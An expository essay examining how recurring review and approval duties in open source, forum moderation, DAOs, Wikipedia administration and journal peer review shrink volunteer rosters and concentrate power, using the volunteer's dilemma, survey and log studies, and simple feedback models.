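# How the Burden of Oversight Shrinks Participation and Concentrates Power

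## What oversight duties are and who bears their cost

An oversight duty is a recurring task of checking, approving, moderating or voting on what other people have done or proposed. Open-source software, online forums, organisations that govern themselves by online vote, and companies that test AI models before release all depend on such duties. The people entitled or expected to carry out a duty form its roster. Most of them get little reward for the work, and many get none. One hypothesis is that the work shrinks the roster over time, and that the people who remain are unrepresentative of those who started and end up in charge.

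### Four duties

A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code. In many open-source projects anyone can submit one, and a maintainer, who can accept or reject changes, has to work out what the author intended, look at the tests, ask questions and decide. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners with experience of code review. They treat reviewers' attention as a limited resource, and a large or badly explained request as one that shifts effort from its author to its reviewer. AI coding tools have reduced the effort of producing a change without necessarily reducing the effort of reviewing it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describes how the backlog delays decisions, which strains maintainers and keeps contributors waiting.

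Forum moderators remove posts, ban accounts and settle complaints. On Reddit, volunteers do this work in topic forums called "subreddits". For *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022), Li, Hecht and Chancellor obtained private activity logs covering 126 subreddits and more than 900 moderators. They found that counting only publicly visible actions drastically underestimates the labour. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (2022) points out that even the private logs give only a lower bound on moderators' time. For example, the logs don't record the time a moderator spends reading a long argument and rightly deciding to leave it alone.

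A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is an online body whose members vote, usually with one vote per token they hold. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) describes the usual cycle. Holders keep their votes or delegate them, and someone with enough tokens submits a proposal containing executable code. A voting period follows, and a proposal that wins a majority and meets the quorum takes effect after a delay. The code may move money out of a shared treasury, so someone should read it. Typically about 5% of circulating tokens take part in a vote, though *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found average participation of about 64% of voting power in one family of DAOs.

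The last example is the red team, a group whose job is to find harmful or faulty behaviour in a system before others do. Someone testing an AI model writes prompts designed to draw out such behaviour, records what happened and grades how serious it was. When the developer changes the model, much of the testing has to start again. Many red teamers are paid, unlike the typical forum moderator.

In all four cases the reviewer spends the time and attention, but the benefit goes to everyone who uses the software, reads the forum, holds the token or talks to the model. Good work is also hard to see, because when a maintainer catches a security hole, users just get a program that works as they expected, and nobody thanks the maintainer. New items also keep arriving in the queue. The duties differ in how many people they need. One competent maintainer can often settle a pull request, whereas a DAO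 vote needs a quorum.

### Why shared benefits go unprovided

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) gave the standard account of why work of this kind goes undone. It argued that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, as people had tended to assume. Each member receives the benefit whether or not they helped, so a member who helps bears the full burden of their effort but receives only a share of what it produces. That share is a tenth in a group of ten identical members and a millionth in a group of a million (Olson, 2008, in the dictionary entry *collective action*), even if all the members fully agree about the goal.

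Olson's examples include large meetings, where each participant puts little effort into studying the issues because they know their own study will hardly alter the decision. Another is shareholders, who have the legal power to dismiss bad managers. But a small shareholder who organised a revolt would do the work while most of the gain went to the others. As an exception, Olson noted that most attempts to overthrow a company's management come from people who want to run the company themselves.

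Olson saw two ways around this problem. In a small enough group, one member may gain enough from the job to do it alone, and that member then tends to do it for everyone. A group can also use selective incentives, which are rewards and penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. Olson counted respect and friendship among them. The theory predicts too little cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives a central place to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who documented groups that, under certain conditions, managed shared resources without state regulation or private ownership.

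### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) reduced the problem to a small game. N people decide at the same time whether to volunteer for a task that only one of them needs to do. If anyone volunteers, everyone receives a benefit b, and each volunteer bears a cost c, which is smaller than b. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets nothing.

Volunteering yields b − c for certain. Holding back yields b if at least one of the other N − 1 people steps forward. Suppose everyone volunteers with the same probability p. For that to be an equilibrium, where nobody gains by switching, the two choices must pay equally well:

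b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

Rearranging gives

p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

and the chance that nobody acts is (1 − p)^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, then with two people, each volunteers 80% of the time and the task goes undone 4% of the time. With ten people, each volunteers only about 16% of the time, and the task goes undone more often, about 17% of the time.

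Experiments support the prediction about individuals much better than the one about groups. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, but that cases with no volunteer became rarer. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) ran the game once with 648 people in groups of 3, 15, 39 and about 100, for a benefit of 10 euros and a cost of 5 or 8. In the group of about 100 with the lower cost, 21% volunteered, compared with less than 1% under the formula. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, while many groups of three had none. However, making a single decision in a laboratory is very different from reviewing hundreds of pull requests a year.

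The formula predicts that a smaller roster is more likely to get a task done if the burden of each task stays the same. When that burden is a fifth of the benefit, cutting the group from ten to five raises each member's chance of volunteering from 16% to about 33% and lowers the chance that nobody acts from 17% to 13%. But suppose that halving the roster doubles the load per reviewer (the work arriving divided by the active roster), and that this doubles the burden of each further task to two fifths of the benefit. Then the task goes undone 32% of the time. So the argument that shrinkage causes more shrinkage depends on how steeply the burden of one more review rises with the number already done.

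### Motivated reviewers and interested parties

People may volunteer more than the formula implies because some want to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) looked for such people. They gave 10 dollars to everyone in a small group except one member, and let the others offer to give up 1 or 4 dollars so that this member would end up with as much as the donor. Only the first to offer paid. Between 15% and 36% of subjects, depending on the treatment, volunteered at the first possible instant, which makes sense only for someone who would rather help than leave it to someone else. When the experimenters named donors publicly, raising the cost from 1 dollar to 4 cut this share from 36% to 19%.

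Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that these people are enough to overcome free riding unless a task needs widespread participation. That condition matters for oversight because a vote is supposed to collect a breadth of opinion that a keen minority cannot supply, even if it can clear a queue of pull requests. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, finds a similar division of labour in a theoretical model, where larger groups contain some people who always volunteer and others who never do.

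Here, a motivated reviewer is someone with unusually strong commitment or opinions, who may have nothing personal at stake. An interested party gains or loses from the decision under review, like Olson's shareholder who wants the manager's job. A clearer example comes from DAOs, where managers of improvement proposals earned a market-adjusted return of 9.5% through insider trading, according to research cited in *Slaying the Dragon* (2025). Both kinds of people turn up when others stay home, and an attendance record doesn't show whether someone is one, the other or both.

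### Three ways to lose participation

A roster of 100 people that loses 20 a year and gains 20 stays the same size. If departures rise to 30, it falls to 90 because of attrition. If departures stay at 20 but only 10 people join, it also falls to 90, this time because of a recruitment shortfall. Exit interviews would turn up nothing unusual in the second case, because everyone who left would have left anyway.

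Disengagement doesn't change the headcount. Suppose all 100 members stay, but 40 of them stop reading what they approve. If 1,200 items arrive in a year, the load on each remaining reader rises from 12 items to 20, while the membership list stays the same.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) quotes one open-source practitioner who reported that several sub-organisations of the Python project were taking the year off because of burnout. Another said their project had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years, which protects its current reviewers but may leave it with fewer in the future. These are individual accounts and don't show the rate at which projects are losing people.

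### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few people do the reviewing or hold the decisive votes. For example, ten reviewers, A to J, might handle 40, 20, 10, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 items respectively, for a total of 100 in a month.

The three most active people on the roster of ten did 70% of the work. The simplest measure of concentration is the top-ten share, the fraction of the work that the ten most active people do. That share is always 100% on a roster of ten, so a smaller cut-off makes more sense here.

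The Gini index runs from 0, where everyone does the same amount, to nearly 1, where one person does everything. Ranking the reviewers from least to most active, multiplying each reviewer's count by their rank, and adding the results gives 813. Doubling that, dividing by the number of people (N) times the number of items (10 × 100), and subtracting (N + 1)/N, or 11/10, gives a Gini index of 0.53.

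The remaining measure, which writers on blockchains call the Nakamoto coefficient, is the smallest number of people who together hold a majority. A and B did 60 of the 100 items, so the number is two. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) reports a coefficient of about 20 for the pools that hold members' stake on Cardano, a large blockchain.

These measures can move in opposite directions, as two changes to the invented roster show.

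| | Original ten | F to J leave, A takes over their 15 items | Ten people who never review join the original ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-three share | 70% | 85% | 70% |
| Gini index | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Smallest majority | 2 | 1 | 2 |

When the five least active people leave, A alone does most of the work, but the Gini index falls because the people at the bottom of the ranking have gone. Anyone who tracks a shrinking roster only by its Gini index could therefore report growing equality while one person takes over.

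In real data, too, measures of concentration depend on who is counted. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) measured how evenly supporters spread across delegates in Uniswap, a DAO that governs a token exchange. The Gini index was 0.08 across all delegates and 0.71 among those with more than one supporter. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) measures Uniswap's Nakamoto coefficient against the quorum and shows that it also depends on whether addresses that cannot vote are counted.

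### The proposed chain

Put together, the hypothesis has five links:

1. Load per reviewer rises, because more work arrives or fewer people share it.
2. The higher load drives some reviewers away, puts newcomers off, or leads members to approve without real scrutiny. Each of these raises the load on whoever is still reviewing.
3. The people who remain differ from the ones who left. They care more, or they have more to gain.
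4. This remainder does most of the reviewing and holds the votes that decide.
5. The few turn that position into lasting control and, in the worst case, capture, meaning that a group runs the oversight body for its own ends.

Any link can fail while the others hold. For example, a core group of tireless maintainers with no stake in the outcome could satisfy the first four links for years without capturing anything.

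The closest published study of how the burden of oversight shrinks participation and concentrates power is about decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). In *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance*, Tchuente (2026) followed 136 DAOs by quarter from 2020 to 2022 and compared each with itself over time. Up to about nine proposals a quarter, 10% more proposals went with roughly 11% more active voters, but beyond that point the same increase went with only about 6% more. Voting power also became more concentrated as the number of proposals per active voter rose, steeply at first and then slowly. In the median DAO-quarter, the top three voters cast 89% of the voting power used.

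This fits the first and fourth links better than the second. The number of voters kept growing past the threshold, but more slowly, so the rosters in Tchuente's data fell behind their work without shrinking. Measurement is also a concern, because a quarter with few voters will tend to show both a high load per voter and a high concentration, whatever kept the others away. Tchuente reruns the analysis with a different count of voters to address this, and presents the results as descriptive, since a dispute or a fight over the treasury could produce a burst of proposals and a concentrated vote at the same time.

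## Why reviewers leave and too few replace them

Some of Wikipedia's reviewer rosters have shrunk outright, unlike the DAO rosters that Tchuente followed, and the site's public logs record arrivals and departures. These reviewers are administrators, volunteers who can delete pages, block users and restrict who may edit an article. An editor becomes an administrator through a "request for adminship", a public discussion in which other editors question the candidate, who typically needs the support of about two-thirds of them.

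*Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues, 2026) studied administrators in 284 language editions of Wikipedia, each of which governs itself. The researchers work for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site. They analysed logs from January 2018 to June 2025, and in late 2024 they surveyed the English, Spanish, French, Indonesian, Polish and Russian editions. On those six editions, 805 of the 1,285 administrators responded, as did 2,244 of the 6,915 people invited as "potential administrators", who met the formal requirements but had never applied. The researchers also interviewed five current and seven former administrators.

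An administrator is counted here as active in a month if he or she took at least one logged action, such as blocking a user. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of active administrators rose in 51% of the Wikipedia editions studied and stayed the same in 33%. But it fell in 14 of the 21 editions with the most active administrators, and it fell furthest on English Wikipedia.

Administrators left those 14 editions at a steady rate from year to year, with few spikes. In 10 of the editions, consistently fewer administrators joined than left. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues conclude that the decline comes mainly from recruiting too few administrators and that attrition is not unusually high.

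### Shrinking at a steady rate of attrition

If a fraction *a* of a roster leaves each year and *r* people join, the roster settles at *r/a*. With 10% leaving and 10 people joining, it settles at 100. If recruitment then drops to 5 a year, the roster falls to about 80 after five years and 67 after ten, on its way to 50, even though each member is no more likely to leave than before. Doubling the share who leave, with recruitment still at 10, would also bring the roster down to 50, but faster.

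In this example, yearly departures fall with the roster, from 10 to fewer than 7. If a shrinking roster instead loses the same number of people every year, the share leaving is rising. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues plot the number of departures, so some of the steadiness they describe could hide a slow rise in the rate.

Departures are counted when administrators lose their rights, but people can stop working long before that. In 2023, about 400 of English Wikipedia's 911 administrators were active in a typical month. In the four shrinking editions where recruitment did not consistently lag behind departures, much of the fall in activity may come from administrators who stopped working but kept their rights.

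The logs give mixed evidence on whether the remaining administrators have more to do. On English Wikipedia, administrative actions doubled from about 103,000 a month in 2018 to 210,000 in 2024, while the number of active administrators fell. But in 8 of the 14 shrinking editions, total actions fell. On Dutch Wikipedia they dropped from about 23,500 a month to 10,200, so the average administrator logged less work than before unless the edition also lost more than half of its active administrators. However, the logs record only finished work, and overstretched administrators might also finish less. Automation can also distort the totals, which is probably why Spanish Wikipedia's rose almost fourteenfold with fewer administrators.

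### What current administrators cannot tell us about quitting

Of the current administrators who answered, 86.9% said they rarely or never considered quitting, and 67.8% said never. About three-quarters expected to still be administrators in two years.

A survey of current administrators misses those who have already quit. If ten out of a hundred burned out and resigned every January, a survey of the rest every February would find them content each year. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues acknowledge this survivorship bias. They add that unhappy administrators may be less likely to answer a survey, and that those who do answer may not like to admit they are thinking of leaving. Their main conclusion is based on the logs and doesn't depend on the survey answers.

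The answers are also compatible with a fair amount of attrition. If everyone who did not expect to stay two years left within that time, the roster would lose about 13% a year.

The interviews with former administrators are limited evidence, because there were only seven and the researchers mostly approached people who still edited Wikipedia or attended its events. They left out anyone who had been banned, and nobody who had gone completely inactive replied. The former administrators gave three main reasons for leaving: changes in their lives that took away their free time, conflict with other editors or administrators, and burnout from feeling obliged to do administrative work instead of the tasks they enjoyed. One, from French Wikipedia, had spent months feeling guilty about not doing enough and decided that staying on would be irresponsible.

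### Why eligible editors don't apply

Most potential administrators on English and Polish Wikipedia had little or no interest in the job (62.7% and 58.1%). Across the six editions, those without much interest most often said that they would rather edit articles (66.2%), that administrative work takes too much time (54.7%) and that they feared conflict with other editors (34.7%). On French Wikipedia, 55.1% mentioned conflict.

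Few of them blamed the selection process, although the ones who did were emphatic about it. Current administrators were more critical as a group. Just over half said it was too difficult to become an administrator, and only 7.6% said it was too easy. They found the unofficial requirements more of a problem than the official ones. On English and Indonesian Wikipedia, for example, interviewees said that a candidate needs an existing administrator as a sponsor, and that voters may hold a self-nomination against the candidate. Current administrators therefore have some say over who joins them.

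The obstacle also varies between editions. Indonesian Wikipedia had 47 administrators and only 24 other editors who met the formal requirements, so it could run out of candidates even if all of them wanted the job. Spanish Wikipedia had 56 administrators and 13,694 eligible editors, but 79.1% of the eligible editors who responded knew little or nothing about how to apply. On English Wikipedia, if the respondents were typical, up to 1,800 eligible editors were at least somewhat interested, more than twice the number of administrators, so a shortage of willing people can't be the whole explanation there. That edition has since reformed its selection process.

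### What people who quit say

In *Why do volunteer content moderators quit?*, Schöpke-Gonzalez, Atreja and colleagues (2024) surveyed volunteer moderators of Facebook groups and subreddits and found that their reasons for quitting were related to psychological distress. The distress came from struggles with other moderators, harmful behaviour by the leaders of moderation teams, and having too little time. Much of the earlier research had tried to make detecting toxic posts easier or less upsetting, which would not help a moderator who is leaving because of a colleague.

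In *Volunteer Retention, Burnout and Dropout in Online Voluntary Organizations*, Konieczny (2018) surveyed more than 100 of English Wikipedia's most prolific editors about why people cut back or stop, and conflict also stood out in their answers. But conflict alone can't be enough to make people leave, because 95.8% of the current administrators in the Wikimedia survey had experienced it too. Measuring how much it matters would require comparing the amount and kind of conflict that leavers and stayers experienced.

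Time pressure is also common among people who stay. *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025) reports that teenage moderators on the chat platform Discord brought up work-life balance more often than any other difficulty, including exposure to harmful content. Some had watched senior colleagues solve the problem by moving into higher-level roles that took less time, which let them gain authority while doing less of the routine work.

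In *Why do People Give Up FLOSSing?*, Miller, Widder and colleagues surveyed people who had stopped or nearly stopped contributing to free/libre open source software (FLOSS). They used activity records from GitHub, the main website for hosting open-source code, to find people who had made at least 100 code changes in each of three consecutive half-years and then no more than five in the next. They emailed 702 of them a single open question about why they had cut back, and 151 gave usable answers. Two researchers sorted the answers into 17 categories, and one answer could count towards several.

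| Reason for stopping | Times mentioned |
|---|---|
| New job that doesn't support open-source work | 37 |
| Changed role or project | 25 |
| Lost interest | 24 |
| No time, for personal reasons | 23 |
| Left a job where they contributed | 16 |
| Lack of peer support | 16 |
| No time because of a new job | 15 |
| No time, without further detail | 15 |
| Problems with GitHub or the industry | 14 |

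The remaining eight categories had 12 mentions or fewer each, and none of the 17 is simply "too much reviewing". The closest is probably lack of peer support, since one respondent described a company project that more and more other projects depended on while hardly anyone outside the company was willing to help. The survey may undercount exhaustion, because a fifth of the people invited answered and perhaps the most exhausted ignored the email. It is also easier to tell a stranger that you changed jobs than to admit that you couldn't stand the users any more.

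Miller and colleagues therefore checked the answers against behaviour. They compared 103 people who had quit with 103 similarly active people who had not, using a survival model, which estimates how much each factor changes the risk of quitting at a given time. Starting or leaving a job or a course of study within the past year multiplied the risk by 2.48. The risk was also higher for people who worked mostly in office hours, who are the most likely to be contributing as part of a job.

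The model also roughly measures reviewing by whether an above-average share of someone's activity went into handling pull requests and reported problems instead of writing code. People with a high share had 1.43 times the risk of quitting, but this was not statistically significant. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are consistent with a small protective effect, no effect or a doubling of the risk. The measure also reflects only reviewing's share of someone's work, not how much reviewing they did. The result is therefore weak evidence that reviewing is harmless, though people sometimes misread results like this as showing that it is.

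People who write code don't necessarily review it. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) comes closer to reviewers by surveying people who had maintained projects that then became inactive. Thirty said they had lost interest (a category that includes changing jobs), 27 said they had no time, and only three mentioned conflict between developers. Conflict may matter more among moderators because they work in teams and handle other people's quarrels every day, whereas many open-source projects have only one or two maintainers.

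Some contributors who leave come back. Among the core developers surveyed for *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (2021), half of those who gave personal reasons for returning cited work-related ones, such as a new job or a bug that was blocking their own work, and about 13% had paused coding because they had changed roles within the community, for example to manage a project or mentor newcomers. A count of code changes would record these people as losses even if they had just become reviewers.

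### How filtering out bad work turns away newcomers

Reviewers with too much to check can check faster or make submitting harder. Either response protects current reviewers but can discourage people who might have joined them.

English Wikipedia grew rapidly until March 2007, when it had 56,400 active editors, then began to shrink. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) suspected that the community's defences against vandalism were partly responsible. If later newcomers had been worse, though, rejecting more of them would have meant the defences were working. To check, the researchers and some Wikipedia volunteers rated the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates. The share who were at least trying to help fell from 92% in early 2005 to 80% in early 2006, then held roughly steady.

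Other editors became more likely to undo the work of these well-meaning newcomers. In the first half of 2006, they undid the work of 6.1% of the newcomers during their first session. A year later the figure was 18.2%. Over the same year, the share still editing at least two months after their first session fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. Well-meaning newcomers whose work was undone had about 40% lower odds of staying than the others, after adjusting for the year they joined and how much they edited in their first session.

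The extra rejections can account for only part of the decline in retention. They affected about 12% of well-meaning newcomers, and only about a quarter of those would have stayed if they had not been rejected. Even if all of that quarter left because of the rejection, that would explain about 3 of the 14 percentage points by which retention fell. Deleted articles, which Halfaker and colleagues counted separately, would explain some more. But in their model, retention also falls over the years for reasons that rejection does not explain.

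The way editors rejected edits may explain part of the remainder. By 2010, about 40% of the rejections of well-meaning newcomers were made with software built to deal with vandalism quickly. One such program, Huggle, shows an editor a queue of suspicious changes to approve or undo with a single click. When newcomers tried to discuss a rejection, Huggle users replied 7% of the time, compared with 56% in 2010 for editors who had undone the change by hand. Halfaker and colleagues found that rejection with such a tool was associated with a further drop in retention, although the estimate for well-meaning newcomers is very imprecise. They also note that without the tools, volunteers would have needed substantially more effort to protect the encyclopedia.

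Other wikis have followed the same pattern. Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018) describes a replication on 769 wikis hosted by the company Wikia. On average, they also grew, levelled off and declined, and as they aged, editors rejected more newcomers and fewer newcomers stayed. Because the wikis peaked in different years, Facebook and smartphones are unlikely to have caused the declines. The replication could not test the effect of the software because too few of the wikis used any. According to the paper, no one has yet explained the life cycle satisfactorily.

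Better evidence of cause and effect comes from wikis that suddenly changed their rules. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) studied 136 wikis that began to require contributors to log in. Bad contributions fell sharply, but most of the lost contributions were good. People who already had accounts also contributed less, apparently because anonymous edits, even poor ones, had prompted them to contribute. *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites* (Joseph, 2025) reports that one site's measures stopped more than 70% of bad content but also reduced good content by 20 to 40%. Nobody in the community had noticed the loss of good content. Moderators can see the vandalism that gets through, but they have no way to see useful edits that people decide not to make.

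Slow reviews can drive contributors away, just as strict ones can. One developer interviewed for *Why do developers take breaks from contributing to OSS projects?* (2019) sent a project about 60 code changes, got no reply and stopped for the time being. If the maintainers didn't reply because they were too busy, their backlog drove away someone who might have shared the work. Projects that stop accepting outside contributions to avoid being overwhelmed by AI-generated code run a similar risk.

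### Which causes come from workload

Some reviewers leave because they change jobs, graduate or have children, and most of these events would have happened even with no work waiting. Every volunteer roster steadily loses people this way, and managers can do little about it except recruit. Workload is not the main cause of quarrels between moderators either, though a moderator who bans twice as many people probably gets into more arguments with users.

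"No time" is harder to classify, because people can run out of time when the duty grows or when their other commitments do. It would help to ask in surveys whether they would have stayed if the work had taken half as long. Without that information, nobody can say how much of the attrition in these surveys comes from workload, although the former administrators who described burnout show that some of it does.

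People also stay out for mixed reasons. Unwritten standards for candidates and ignorance of the role would keep some people out even if the work were light. But more than half of the uninterested potential administrators thought the job would take too much time, and Wikipedia's editors built their fast rejection tools to cope with a flood of edits. The evidence that workload keeps people from joining is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them leave. Reducing the workload might do little to prevent resignations but more to attract applicants, and a manager who tracked only resignations would conclude that the change had failed.

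## How growing volume and shrinking rosters feed each other

Each resignation leaves the same work to fewer people. If the heavier load makes the next resignation more likely, a roster could keep shrinking long after the original cause of the decline has ended. Tired reviewers may also make more mistakes, and if that encourages people to submit more weak work, the load grows even on a roster that loses nobody. Both are feedback loops, in which an effect adds to its own cause. Simple models help distinguish loops that end in collapse from those that only make a bad situation somewhat worse.

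### When departures raise the load on those who remain

Suppose *r* people join a roster each month and its members share the work equally. A fraction *h0* would leave each month even if there were no work. Each monthly hour of reviewing per person adds *k* to that fraction. If the work comes to W hours a month and the roster has N people, each of them does W/N hours, and the share who leave each month is

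h0 + k × (W/N)

Multiplying by N gives the number who leave, h0 × N + kW. The roster holds steady when that number equals the number who join, so

N = (r − kW)/h0

Suppose two people join each month (*r* = 2), 2% leave each month for reasons unrelated to the work (*h0* = 0.02), and ten more hours of reviewing per person raise the monthly departure rate by one percentage point (*k* = 0.001). These numbers are assumptions, not estimates from any real roster.

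| Work per month | Steady roster | Hours per reviewer | Share leaving each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 2% |
| 1,000 hours | 50 | 20 | 4% |
| 1,500 hours | 25 | 60 | 8% |
| 1,800 hours | 10 | 180 | 20% |
| 2,000 hours | None | – | – |

Increasing the work from 1,000 hours to 1,500 halves the roster, so the load per reviewer triples. A manager who assumed the roster would stay the same size would expect the load to rise by only half.

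The decline is slow, though. If the work jumps from 1,000 hours to 1,500, a roster of 50 falls to about 45 after one year, 37 after three and 32 after five. The roster also recovers slowly from sudden losses. If ten of the 50 reviewers leave at once and the work stays at 1,000 hours, the roster takes almost three years to regain half the loss, because the remaining 40 are busier and so more likely to leave. With attrition fixed at 4%, regaining half would take about a year and a half.

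Below 2,000 hours, the roster shrinks to a new level and stops, because overwork causes kW people a month to leave however many share the work. At 1,000 hours, that is one person a month whether the roster has 50 people or 25. The smaller roster loses a larger share of its members to overwork, but it loses fewer people to new jobs and graduations, so at some point arrivals match total departures.

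A true downward spiral happens only if attrition rises more steeply than hours. Suppose the extra attrition depends on the square of the hours, so that 10 hours a month add half a percentage point and 40 hours add eight. With 800 hours of work a month, two rosters are now steady, one of 80 people doing 10 hours each and one of 20 people doing 40 hours each, but the roster of 20 is unstable. A roster that falls from 80 to 30 will grow back, but one that falls to 15 loses people faster than they arrive and keeps shrinking until nobody is left.

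Nobody seems to have measured *k* or tested which curve is closer to the truth. If *k* were zero, the roster would stay at 100 whatever the workload, and Miller and colleagues could not rule that out for open-source contributors with their survival model. The curves are also based on constant recruitment, which is probably too optimistic, since the Wikipedia evidence suggests that workload discourages people from joining.

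The assumption that the remaining reviewers do all the work is probably too pessimistic. In the table, ten people each do 180 hours a month, which is more than a full-time job, and volunteers would refuse long before that. Suppose instead that everyone stops at 20 hours a month. Attrition then never exceeds 4% and the roster stays at 50, but if 1,500 hours of work arrive each month, 500 go undone. This is closer to what Tchuente found in DAOs. So a stable roster is not good evidence that reviewers are keeping up with the work.

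### When poor review invites more submissions

In peer review, scholarly journals ask outside researchers, usually unpaid, to judge manuscripts before publication. Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model how authors' choices can increase this work even if no reviewers leave. They adapt a model of grant competitions by the economists Adda and Ottaviani.

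Every author in the model has one finished manuscript. An elite journal has room for a fixed share of the manuscripts, and a "mega-journal" publishes the rest. Manuscript quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and authors know only roughly how good their own work is.

Submitting to the elite journal has a cost *c*, which includes the delay if the paper is rejected, and acceptance is worth *v*. Submitting is therefore worthwhile if the chance of acceptance is at least *c/v*. For example, if acceptance is worth five times the cost, the chance must be at least 20%.

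Reviewers give each submission a score equal to its true quality plus a random error, and the journal accepts the highest-scoring submissions until it is full. Bergstrom and Gross call the size of this error "review noise." At first the journal sends every submission to reviewers, so the load is the share of all authors who submit.

In equilibrium, the least confident author who submits has a c/v chance of acceptance, and the accepted manuscripts fill the journal. Only one combination of load and acceptance standard satisfies both conditions. For example, suppose the journal has room for 20 of every 100 manuscripts, v is five times c, and the errors of authors and reviewers each have a standard deviation of 1. Then about 55 of every 100 authors submit. If the standard deviation of the reviewers' errors doubles, about 66 do.

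More people submit because noise weakens the link between quality and acceptance. Good manuscripts fail more often. If the same people submitted and the weakest of them still had a c/v chance of acceptance, the journal would have empty pages, so it has to lower its standard. That raises the weakest submitter's chance above c/v, and authors who had been slightly too pessimistic to submit now find it worthwhile.

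To complete the feedback loop, Bergstrom and Gross assume that a higher load makes reviews noisier. Editors invite their most accurate reviewers first, so when more manuscripts arrive, they must either give those reviewers more work or invite less accurate ones.

How much this loop matters depends on how quickly accuracy falls as reviewers' load grows. In one illustration, Bergstrom and Gross set reviewers' error at 0.25 plus the square root of the load. Doubling the value of acceptance then raises submissions from about 54 per 100 authors to about 77. With no loss of accuracy, they would still have risen to about 74. The loop therefore accounts for only about three of the roughly 23 extra submissions, and the higher value of acceptance accounts for the rest. At this rate, 100 extra submissions worsen reviews enough to attract roughly 13 more, those attract one or two, and the growth stops.

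The loop would run away only if 100 extra submissions attracted at least 100 more. Bergstrom and Gross accept that this could happen in principle and would end with every author submitting every manuscript. They think it unlikely under reasonable settings, and add that peer review has not completely unravelled so far. However, their formula for accuracy is illustrative rather than measured, so the model cannot be used to estimate how close any real journal is to that point.

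Even a weak feedback loop can make a disruption last longer. After a temporary surge in submissions, reviews stay noisy for a while, which keeps submissions high and so prolongs the noise. Bergstrom and Gross suggest this as one plausible reason why a change in reviewers' behaviour after the COVID-19 pandemic has persisted.

### Several journals and one pool of reviewers

Authors can usually submit a rejected paper to another journal. Bergstrom and Gross therefore split the elite journal in their model into several equally good ones with the same total room. The journals don't know which manuscripts their rivals have already rejected, and authors grow more pessimistic with each rejection. In their numerical example, fewer authors submit at all, but those who do can try several times, and the total review load rises. Readers get better papers, while authors and reviewers are worse off. Noise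 in review makes this more severe because authors learn less from each rejection and are more inclined to try again.

In the extreme case, authors know exactly how good their work is and can keep resubmitting it forever. If journals have room for 20 of 100 manuscripts, only the best 20 authors submit, and each continues until a journal accepts. Every submitted manuscript is eventually published, so reviewers no longer select among them. Review only deters the other 80 authors by making acceptance uncertain. If v is five times c, the weakest of the 20 would need five attempts on average, and somebody has to review each one.

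Editors can keep a manuscript from adding to reviewers' work by desk-rejecting it, which means turning it down without sending it to reviewers. In the version with one journal, desk rejection benefits authors, readers and reviewers, as long as the editor's judgment is reasonably accurate. But journals that share reviewers have too little reason to use it, because the journal that requests a review gets all the information from it, while the added fatigue among reviewers affects every journal.

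Some journals rely heavily on desk rejection. Cyberpsychology's *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* (2026) reports 507 submissions in the first half of 2026 and a desk rejection rate of 91%, which would leave about 46 manuscripts for reviewers. The editors say they receive more manuscripts but that a smaller proportion are good enough to send out. At a journal like this, a surge in submissions mostly adds to the editors' work.

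The model does not let authors put less effort into a manuscript, although they might well do so if they expected careless reviews. It also assumes that reviewers never quit, so it shows how the load can grow on a stable roster but does not cover a shrinking one. Bergstrom and Gross do point out that a journal with unpaid reviewers cannot attract more of them by raising wages, as an ordinary employer would.

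### Why editors send more invitations

ScholarOne, a system many journals use to manage manuscripts, handled 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Do we need revolution in peer review* (2026). If AI makes a manuscript easier to prepare, *c* falls, which has the same effect in the model as a larger prize for acceptance.

Reviewers have also become harder to find. Publons, a service that records researchers' reviewing, used ScholarOne records of more than 10 million submissions and 15 million reviews for its *Global State of Peer Review* (2018). Editors had to send an average of 1.9 invitations for each completed review in 2013 and 2.4 by the end of 2017. Publons projected that the average would reach 3.6 by 2025.

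The projection was too low. Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne, reports in its 2026 study that an editor now needs an average of 4.5 invitations to secure one review, up from 2.3 in 2018 (cited in American Nurse's *The Writing Mind*). The share of invitations that researchers accept fell from 43% in 2018 to 22%, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). Dividing 1 by these shares gives 2.3 and 4.5, so Silverchair must have counted invitations per acceptance. Publons counted invitations per completed review, so the two series aren't exactly comparable. Some people accept and never deliver a review, so the number of invitations per completed review is now probably even higher than 4.5.

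Some journals fare much worse than the average. Cyberpsychology's *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2024* reports 26 review requests per article. Researchers ignored 57% of them and declined another 32%.

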